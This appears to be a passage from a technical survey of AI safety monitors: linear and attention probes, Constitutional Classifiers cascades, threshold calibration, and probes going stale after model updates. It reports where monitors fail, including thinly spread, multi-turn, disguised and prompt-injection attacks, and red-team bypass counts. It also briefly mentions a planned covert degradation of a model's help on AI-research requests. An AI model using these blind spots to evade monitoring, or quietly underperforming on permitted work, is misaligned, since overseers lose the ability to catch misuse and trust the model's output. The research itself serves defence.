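Averaging works poorly when the harmful part of a prompt is short and the rest is long. Suppose harmful tokens score 5, ordinary tokens score −1, and the monitor flags a prompt if its combined score is above 0. The table compares four ways of combining the scores. After each token, the exponential average becomes half the new score plus half the previous average, and the monitor uses the highest value it reaches.

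| Method | 10 harmful tokens out of 20 | 10 harmful tokens out of 1,000 | Harmless, with 1 stray token at 5 out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Exponential average | 4.99 | 4.99 | 2.0 |
| Best 10-token window | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

The average misses the long harmful prompt. The maximum catches it but also flags the harmless one, and such false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would set off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The sliding window gets all three cases right because it requires several suspicious tokens close together, but it would miss harmful content spread thinly over the text.

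### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

The developer next runs the monitor on harmless items that it did not see in training and sets the threshold high enough to flag few of them. This takes more items than one might expect. Suppose the developer uses the highest score among $m$ harmless items as the threshold and flags only what exceeds it. To be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$, the developer needs

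$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Gao calculates that a 5% limit requires 59 independent items. A 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.05% limit requires about 6,000. These numbers don't show how many harmful items the monitor will catch.

The harmless examples used to set the threshold also have to match how the monitor will run. If it checks an agent ten times during a task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will interrupt $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of harmless tasks. The developer should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task.

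Gao's experiments show that a monitor with a high AUC can do badly at a fixed threshold. On one set of high-stakes requests, a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 caught only 64% of positive cases when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms. Gao also tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the data an agent reads contains hostile instructions. One monitor had an AUC of 0.922 but, at its threshold for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed those instructions. Two others had thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. The test was demanding because each case consisted of ten attempts, any of which could raise the alarm. The 38 cases also fell just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. In another setting, Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent harmless items, too few even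 for a 10% limit on false alarms.

### Gemini probes on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes trained on short prompts work on very long ones. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and each was a short request surrounded by code. Training directly on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

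The table gives the main error rates. The attention probes learn how much weight to give each token. All the probes except the one marked "trained on long prompts" were trained only on short prompts and conversations. The last column covers attacks that another model had disguised.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
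|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, exponential average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Maximum token in each head | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Attention in 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

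The linear probes behave much as in the toy example. The attention probe fails because its weights have to add up to 1. If it gives each of ten harmful tokens 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, those ten get 60% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but less than 0.2% in a prompt of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that the probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results it flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks.

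To fix this, they compute the attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and take the highest. This cut the misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 3.0% without training on any long examples. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found another probe that did about as well overall. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point. The team trained each design from 100 starting points, and picking the best one on validation data usually improved the result only slightly.

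Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds and comparing monitors. By that measure, the averaging probe had a test error of only 6.2%, although it missed nearly every long attack. A developer should look at the error on each kind of input separately, because a single summary score can hide a failure like this one.

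The new design solves the problem of length, but not the other shifts. It still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of disguised ones, about twice the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples may help the monitor catch them. The team reports no significant improvement against people who keep adapting their attacks to the monitor, and doubts that a full solution is possible. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

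### Asking a language model only when the probe is unsure

A *cascade* combines a monitor that needs little compute with one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues used a probe with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below $\tau_1$ and as harmful if it is above $\tau_2$. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Sending more made the result worse, since the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. The team also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the two figures probably describe different threshold settings. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost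 saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's version of a cascade protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were named for the written rules that guided their training data. One classifier checked the request and another checked the reply without the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that both missed some harmful exchanges because the meaning of the reply depended on the request. They replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which uses the request to rescore the reply as the model writes it.

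To measure the improvement, the team paid people to attack the system. It counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of it and later replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

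The probe has to judge a reply before it is finished, although the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$ at position $t$, and then weight the loss at each position by

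$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With their setting of $\tau$ = 1, a position that scores 2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight. This is appropriate because a single flag can stop the whole reply. At runtime, the system uses an exponential average instead of the 16-token window because that requires storing only one number.

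The probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$. Combining the two scores helps because the probe's errors and the classifier's are less correlated than those of two text classifiers. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a moderately confident classifier score can outweigh the probe's.

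The team ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. An earlier study reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the 2025 system. In the team's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073%, the exchange classifier 0.038% and the first two-stage version 0.036%. The final system therefore refuses slightly more than its immediate predecessors but needs less compute.

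Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% extra computation on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The new system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the older design.

In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no method that worked on all eight questions. This is encouraging, but one vulnerability is weak evidence that the rate has fallen. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the paid programme also broke the earlier two-stage version on all the questions, with considerable effort and automated tools.

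Anthropic has since applied the same design to cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and a trained classifier that works with the probe to decide whether to block. The training data gives extra weight to long agent tasks. Anthropic expects fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than on Opus 5, and accepts them as a safety margin.

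### Logging, escalating and blocking

The speed of a monitor limits what its flags can trigger. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live models, has *inline* probes, which run before the next token and can stop the request, and *asynchronous* probes, which only observe and report. If an asynchronous probe falls behind, it loses data by default instead of slowing the model. Losing data is acceptable for a log but would be a serious flaw in a safeguard that has to block requests.

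If a monitor raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking, it can log suspect conversations instead. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it replies, including the kind of harm and a priority for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't account for harms that the stronger classifier also missed. On a busy service, a 1% false-positive rate still produces too many false flags for anyone to read, but reviewers can use the priority scores to decide where to start. The method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It runs too late to stop a user from receiving a harmful answer, but the operator can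 still close the account.

Escalating a request to a second monitor uses more computation and adds a short delay, but a harmless user may notice nothing. This makes it acceptable for the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ to flag 5.5% of traffic. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 55,000 of them instead of 500.

Blocking prevents the harm directly, but every false alarm denies someone an answer. Anthropic reduces this problem on its Fable models by using the fallback described in the first section, where the replacement model now depends on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 4.8 still takes over requests about offensive hacking, while Opus 5 takes over those about biology or building advanced language models. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning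 get no answer. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation instead. The checks also cover files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

Anthropic first planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests about building advanced language models, without telling the user. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that after an outcry, the company switched to visibly changing the model instead. Visible interventions also help the operator, because users can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

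A developer can quickly make a blocking monitor stricter or looser. Fable 5 returned in July 2026, after US export controls had forced its withdrawal, with a new classifier that stopped the reported bypass in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Both changes were to the safeguards, so neither required retraining the model.

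### Recovering instead of stopping

Stopping may be dangerous for an agent that acts in the world. A car heading for an obstacle at speed, for example, needs a steering command. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) borrow the *safety filter* from control engineering. A safety filter pairs a monitor with a fallback policy that takes over when the monitor detects danger.

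Their monitor looks further ahead than the next action. Let $\ell(s_t)$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge at time $t$, with negative values for a crash. The value of a situation is the closest call that the best possible driving would produce:

$$V = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over ways of driving. Suppose that turning now would keep the car at least 2 metres clear, but that after one more step straight ahead even the best turn would end 0.5 metres inside the obstacle. Going straight does not cause a crash on the next step, yet the filter rejects it, because it makes a later crash unavoidable.

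Pandya and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to act as both the monitor and the fallback policy in a simulated driving task described in text. When the fallback policy drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the simulator's state succeeded in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training on the task, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%.

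They then let three other language models drive and used the filter only to step in. The filter gave the highest success rate with all three. A guardrail that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, partly because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, but its success rate was no higher than that of the unguarded models. Adding a separately trained fallback policy hardly helped, because the guardrail's monitor predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash, so its warning often came too late for the car to steer away.

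The filter also overestimated its fallback policy's ability to recover, recognising only 56% of the actions from which that policy would fail to do so. In a version where the filter advised a simulated human driver, it intervened in 62% of time steps and lowered the share of runs ending in a crash or a departure from the road from 54.7% to 25.4%.

This kind of recovery needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks lack one. The filter also learns one fixed definition of failure. In their shopping experiment it kept the cart under a budget, and it would have to be retrained to enforce a different rule, such as never buying from an unverified seller.

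## Rechecking a monitor when the model is updated

Updating a model changes the activations that a probe reads. The probe can then go *stale*, meaning that its accuracy or the share of items it flags changes even though the probe itself has not. The right repair depends on whether the update shifted all the probe's scores together or changed their order.

### How an update moves the scores

An update can shift all of a probe's scores, as in the first section's example, stretch them, or bring the harmful and harmless ones closer together. Suppose that before the update, scores average 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts.

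| Effect of the update | Harmless flagged | Harmful caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Adds 1 to every score | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Multiplies every score by 1.3 | 3.7% | 89% | 0.98 |
| Lowers the harmful average to 1.5 | 1.0% | 20% | 0.86 |

Shifting or stretching the scores keeps the prompts in the same order, so a new threshold restores the monitor's accuracy. In the last row, the two groups overlap more, and no threshold can separate them as well as before. This happens if the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts turns 60° away from the probe's weight vector $w$, since only half of the separation (cos 60° = 0.5) then lies along $w$. The model may still represent the distinction as clearly as before, in which case a new probe would detect it.

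Smaller turns have little effect on a probe's AUC. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied distilled models, which are trained to imitate another model's outputs. The safety direction turned by 30° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. In the example above, a turn of 30° would keep 87% of the separation and lower the AUC from 0.983 to 0.967. Other directions in the distilled models turned about as far, so the turn wasn't specific to safety.

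Fine-tuning may also change how often a model uses a direction it already has. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues start from the observation that sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, still work on a chat model when trained on its base version. They propose that fine-tuning keeps the features but changes their distribution. If a feature that a probe uses becomes stronger in ordinary requests, the probe's scores on those requests rise and some cross the threshold.

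### Fine-tuning damages ranking more than quantization does

Duan tested how often ranking fails, using two models (Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B) and four monitors. The monitors were built to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and dangerous requests among harmless ones that sound dangerous (the "refusal" monitor). Duan trained linear probes at six layers, with five random subsets of the training data for each, and then applied the probes unchanged to updated models. This gave 2,520 *cells*, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subset.

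| Update | Updated models | Cells | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 7 | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 6 | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 6 | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 2 | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized model. The two LoRA rows agree because merging an adapter changes only the rounding. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models, but the cells are far from independent, since they come from only 21 updated models, and the QLoRA figure depends on two of them.

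Results varied nearly as much between monitors as between updates. Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Some adapters trained models to rewrite text without personal details, which may have disturbed the activations that the privacy probes read. But the refusal monitor stayed reliable even after an adapter was used to train refusals, so training a behaviour does not always make its monitor unreliable.

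When a monitor's AUC falls slightly, its detection rate at a strict threshold can fall by more. The median AUC of the monitors for harmful requests fell by 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by 10 percentage points.

Most of the information that the old probe no longer detected was still in the updated model. Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tried *realignment*, which needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h'$ back to the old one, and gives $Ah'$ to the old probe. Of the 216 cells in this test, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them.

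Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. The results were usually much better than this lenient standard required. The update lowered the privacy monitors' AUC from 0.855 by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the monitors worse, so the method depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

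### The flag rate can change while ranking holds

False alarms can multiply after a real update even when AUC stays the same, as the first section warned. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, kept the probe and threshold fixed, and measured the rate again after an update. They used 16 pairs of publicly released models and two safety datasets, which gave 18 cells. The table shows six of them.

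| Update | False-positive rate, multiple of old rate | Harmful caught, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
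| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's multiple is slightly higher than the ratio of these numbers because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the data.) A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would go from 10,100 false alarms a day to 151,200. The AUC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUC changed by more.

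The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one, the last row of the table. In that cell, the monitor went from catching about three quarters of harmful prompts to catching about a third. This failure is easy to miss because the operator sees fewer alarms and no complaints. When Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria for a damaged monitor, which use only AUC, none of the 18 cells met them.

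These counts do not show how often a typical update causes trouble. Of the 11 cells with large changes, 8 were among the 9 that started from base models and received prompts as plain text. The other 9 cells were mostly updates to models that had already learned to follow instructions and received prompts in their usual chat format. The type of update and the format changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In three of the later cells, the update also changed the text around the prompt, such as a default system message, so an operator should treat a new chat template as an update too.

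New hardware appears less worrying. When Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of processor, the activations differed slightly, but the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value.

The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B on general instructions and on safety conversations. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with one of the safety datasets. Longer training did no more damage. At the layer they had chosen for the probe, the safety data moved the average harmless activation by 51 standard deviations. This movement was nearly at a right angle to the probe's direction (a cosine of 0.041), but it still shifted the average by about 51 × 0.041 = 2.1 standard deviations along that direction, towards the harmful side. The general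 data moved the average by 29 standard deviations, but with a cosine of −0.0013, so the shift along the probe's direction was only −0.04. Most of the change from an update can therefore have no effect on the probe, while the small part along its direction is enough to cause many false alarms.

The same shift in scores also multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the threshold is stricter. If scores are normally distributed, raising them all by one standard deviation increases a false-positive rate of 5% to 26%, about 5 times as high. It increases a rate of 1% to 9%, and a rate of 0.05% to 1.1%, which is 22 times as high.

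### How both results can hold

Duan found many monitors whose ranking had been damaged, while Shire and Kim found monitors whose ranking was intact but whose thresholds no longer fitted. These results are compatible because Duan did not measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold, so some of the quantized models that looked safe by AUC could still have had shifted flag rates.

The two studies differ on how much AUC fell. Duan's LoRA updates lowered it by a median of 0.037, and Shire and Kim's by about 0.009. Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the difference, because the models, data, tasks and amounts of training all differed.

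The choice of layer is one likely cause of the difference. Duan pooled the results of six fixed layers, whereas Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer where each probe worked best before the update. At other layers, their probes' AUC fell by up to 0.106.

The way the probes were trained may be another reason the results differ. Duan trained each probe on at most 595 examples, while Shire and Kim used 3,200 and stronger regularisation (a penalty on large probe weights). A probe trained on few examples with a weak penalty can rely on directions in which activations barely vary. Alpman and Altun (2026) compared six models in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* and found that these directions match poorly between models, while high-variance directions match much better. For one set of questions about truthfulness, replacing a probe that relied heavily on low-variance directions with a plain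 difference of averages raised AUC on other models from 0.60 to 0.82. Nobody has repeated this on Duan's updates, but when Shire and Kim weakened the penalty, the largest fall in AUC across all layers grew from 0.106 to 0.157, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Estimating the new flag rate

An operator can estimate the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores. Let these be $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. If the update only shifts and stretches the scores, a prompt that used to score $x$ now scores

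$$x' = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

The monitor flags it if $x'$ reaches the threshold $T$, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0} \ \ge\ \frac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}$$

The left-hand side is the number of standard deviations by which the prompt's old score exceeded the old average. If the scores are roughly normal, the share of harmless prompts that satisfy the condition is

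$$\text{FPR}_{\text{new}} \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. In the earlier example, $\mu_0$ = 0, $\sigma_0$ = 1 and $T$ = 2.33. An update that multiplies every score by 1.3 and then adds 1 gives $\mu_1$ = 1 and $\sigma_1$ = 1.3. The threshold is now only 1.02 standard deviations above the average, so the monitor flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The shift alone would have given 9.2% and the stretch alone 3.7%.

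To test whether these two numbers explain the changes, Shire and Kim applied the shift and stretch to the actual old scores, without assuming a normal distribution. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 cells, but many of those cells had hardly changed, which makes the test easy. Among the 22 cells that had changed more, the method was within that factor in 17, and a version that used only the shift was within it in 9.

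They then used the normal formula as an alarm that goes off when the estimated rate has at least doubled or halved. They tested this on probes at every second layer of the models in the first group, calculating the means and standard deviations from one set of harmless prompts and checking the result on another.

| Check after the update | Damaged monitors detected | Undamaged monitors cleared |
|---|---|---|
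| AUC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of harmless prompts flagged | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting flags works about as well as the formula and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. When the threshold is very strict, collecting more harmless prompts is safer than relying on the formula. At a rate of 0.05%, 1,000 stored prompts would yield only half a flag on average, but the formula's estimate would depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, where a normal curve is least reliable.

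### Repairing a stale monitor

After an update, the operator should first run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many reach the old threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the expected count is 10, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. A count of 13 is therefore little evidence of a change, while 20 is good evidence and 150 is conclusive. The operator needs the stored prompts because their old scores can't be used to check the new model.

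If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can reset the threshold to the score that 1% of the stored prompts now reach. This requires running the prompts through the model once and needs no new labels. In the nine cells for which Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless requests that the monitor will receive. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one collection, then used XSTest, which contains both unsafe questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous, like "How do I kill a Python process?" A probe carried over from another model flagged 31% of the harmless questions, and a probe trained on the model itself flagged 27%, so the threshold was wrong for that kind of prompt with either probe.

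Live traffic is always available, but it is a poor basis for choosing the monitor's new threshold. An operator could set the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of all requests as before. But if harmful requests become more common at the same time, they take up more of that share, leaving less of it for false positives. When harmful requests rose from 1% to 5% of traffic in Shire and Kim's tests, this method lowered the false-positive rate to 12–31% of its target. On one of the two datasets, the monitors then caught only 21–23% of harmful prompts.

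The next step is to measure detection on labelled harmful prompts at the new threshold, because detection at the old one can rise just from the monitor flagging more prompts of every kind. On Mistral-7B, the monitor caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it caught 79.1% at the old threshold, but it also flagged far more harmless prompts. With the threshold reset, it caught 35.1%, so it had become slightly worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

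If detection is too low at an acceptable false-positive rate, the operator should train a new probe on the updated model and set a new threshold for it. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are still available, since the operator only has to run them through the updated model and fit the probe again.

If the labels are gone but the old model can still run, realignment is an alternative, though the threshold still needs checking. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of matrix on three groups of nine updates, and counted how often the false-positive rate ended more than a factor of 1.5 from its target. This happened in all 27 cases with ridge regression, which fits each new activation to the old one as closely as possible while penalising large coefficients, and in 13 with a pure rotation. A regression's predictions usually vary less than the quantities they predict,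 so the realigned scores may be too tightly bunched for the old threshold, though Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. Bunching would barely change AUC, which could explain how realignment can pass Duan's test and fail theirs. Their probes already ranked well before realignment, so their experiment provides little evidence about how useful it is for a probe that no longer ranks well.

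An operator with dozens of monitors may not be able to check them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which ones would lose the most AUC, using information available before the update, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When the operator could recheck only 30% of the cells, choosing them by these predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than using a simpler rule or choosing at random. However, AUC measures only how well a monitor ranks inputs, so a monitor with a small predicted drop may still need a new threshold.

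### Carrying a monitor to another model

Replacing a model with one from another family is a harder case. The two models may have different numbers of layers and different activation sizes, and even if the sizes match, the individual numbers have no common meaning. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by its similarity to a fixed list of example prompts, called *anchors*. Let $g(x)$ be the activations for prompt $x$ from all the layers, joined into one long vector. With $k$ anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the prompt's relative representation is a list of $k$ angles:

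$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}$$

Suppose a prompt has the activation (0.6, 0.8) and two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the prompt's activation and the anchors' are about 53° and 37°. If another model has the same representations rotated by 90°, the prompt becomes (−0.8, 0.6) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). An ordinary probe that reads the first number would get −0.8 instead of 0.6, but the two angles are the same. The operator can therefore reuse a probe trained on the angles, and needs only to run the unlabelled anchors through the new model.

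Bakker and Louizos trained such probes with 300 or 600 anchors and tested them on models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and other families. They chose each source probe by its results on other models for which they had labels. On average, the transferred probes kept 85% of the AUC above chance when predicting unsafe answers and 88% when predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct. For example, a probe with an AUC of 0.90 on its own model is 0.40 above chance, so keeping 85% of that would give it an AUC of 0.84 on the new model.

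An average like this can hide complete failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the transferred probe for mathematical correctness had an AUC of 0.52, little better than guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. Transfer also reduces performance more at low false-positive rates. In one safety test, AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.84, but the share of positive cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 61%. A production monitor would usually have a much stricter threshold.

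Relative representations may also help with ordinary updates. After refusal training with LoRA or QLoRA, the AUC of standard probes on two Qwen models fell by 0.05 to 0.10, while that of the anchored probes fell by at most 0.04. But the anchored probes combined six layers, and each standard probe read only one. Bakker and Louizos also built anchored probes from single layers, which did worse than the standard probes on the larger model. Much of the gain may therefore come from combining layers, and a standard probe on all six would have been a fairer comparison. They also measured only AUC, not the flag rate at a threshold set before the update.

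Alpman and Altun tested a simpler method against this one. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and looked for the rotation $R$ that best maps the old model's activations $a_i$ onto the new model's $b_i$, after subtracting each model's average:

$$\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\ \sum_i \lVert Ra_i - b_i\rVert^2$$

The new model's probe is then $Rw$. The table shows how well different probes detected the unsafe XSTest prompts, with thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms on the harmless ones. The results cover all 30 ordered pairs of six models. Probes marked "averages" use the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

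| Probe | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Trained on the new model, averages | 86.0% |
| Rotated, averages | 81.1% |
| Rotated, logistic regression | 50.7% |
| Relative representation, averages | 40.6% |
| Relative representation, logistic regression | 6.2% |

More flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks, fit the 600 sentences more closely than a rotation did but produced worse probes. Alpman and Altun attribute this to the flexible maps shrinking low-variance directions, which contribute little to the overall fit but which a probe may need. Changing the sentences from encyclopaedia-style prose to a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised the AUC on one test for malicious instructions from 0.78 to 0.89.

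Monitors transfer much less well when the label depends on what the model does. One of Alpman and Altun's monitors predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. Logistic probes had an AUC of 0.82 on their own model and 0.62 after transfer. Much of the drop occurred because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so even a perfect copy of the old monitor would have predicted the original model's behaviour. A developer needs new labels for a monitor of this kind.

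Even for other monitors, transferring a probe saves only a modest amount of labelling. A rotated probe performed about as well as one trained on at most 4 labelled examples from the new model for XSTest, and at most 57 for judging the difficulty of mathematics problems. Transfer is therefore most useful when there is no time to label new texts and the old labelled ones have been deleted or are unavailable because of privacy rules or a supplier's contract.

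### Monitors that read only text

A separate classifier that reads the user's request gives the same text the same score whichever model will answer it. Updating the answering model therefore cannot change the classifier's false-positive rate on a fixed set of requests, so the classifier avoids the problem that Shire and Kim measured. The correct decision on a request may still change, because the new model might fully answer a request that the old one always refused.

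A classifier that reads replies is less insulated from model updates. If the updated model writes longer answers or adds more warnings, the classifier receives text unlike its training data. This is a deployment shift, and the operator should recheck the threshold on replies from the new model. The operator should also recheck it after updating the classifier itself, which in many systems is also a language model.

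Small text classifiers can also be much less accurate than probes to begin with. In Alpman and Altun's tests, MiniLM, a compact text model, had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, compared with 0.97 for probes transferred from another model. MiniLM wrongly flagged 43 of 100 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, while the probes flagged none. Tsatsos found that the best classifier based on short strings of characters reached only 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on a second set of prompts. But on documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions, a simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.84, higher than the transferred probes, which scored 0.72 to 0.76.

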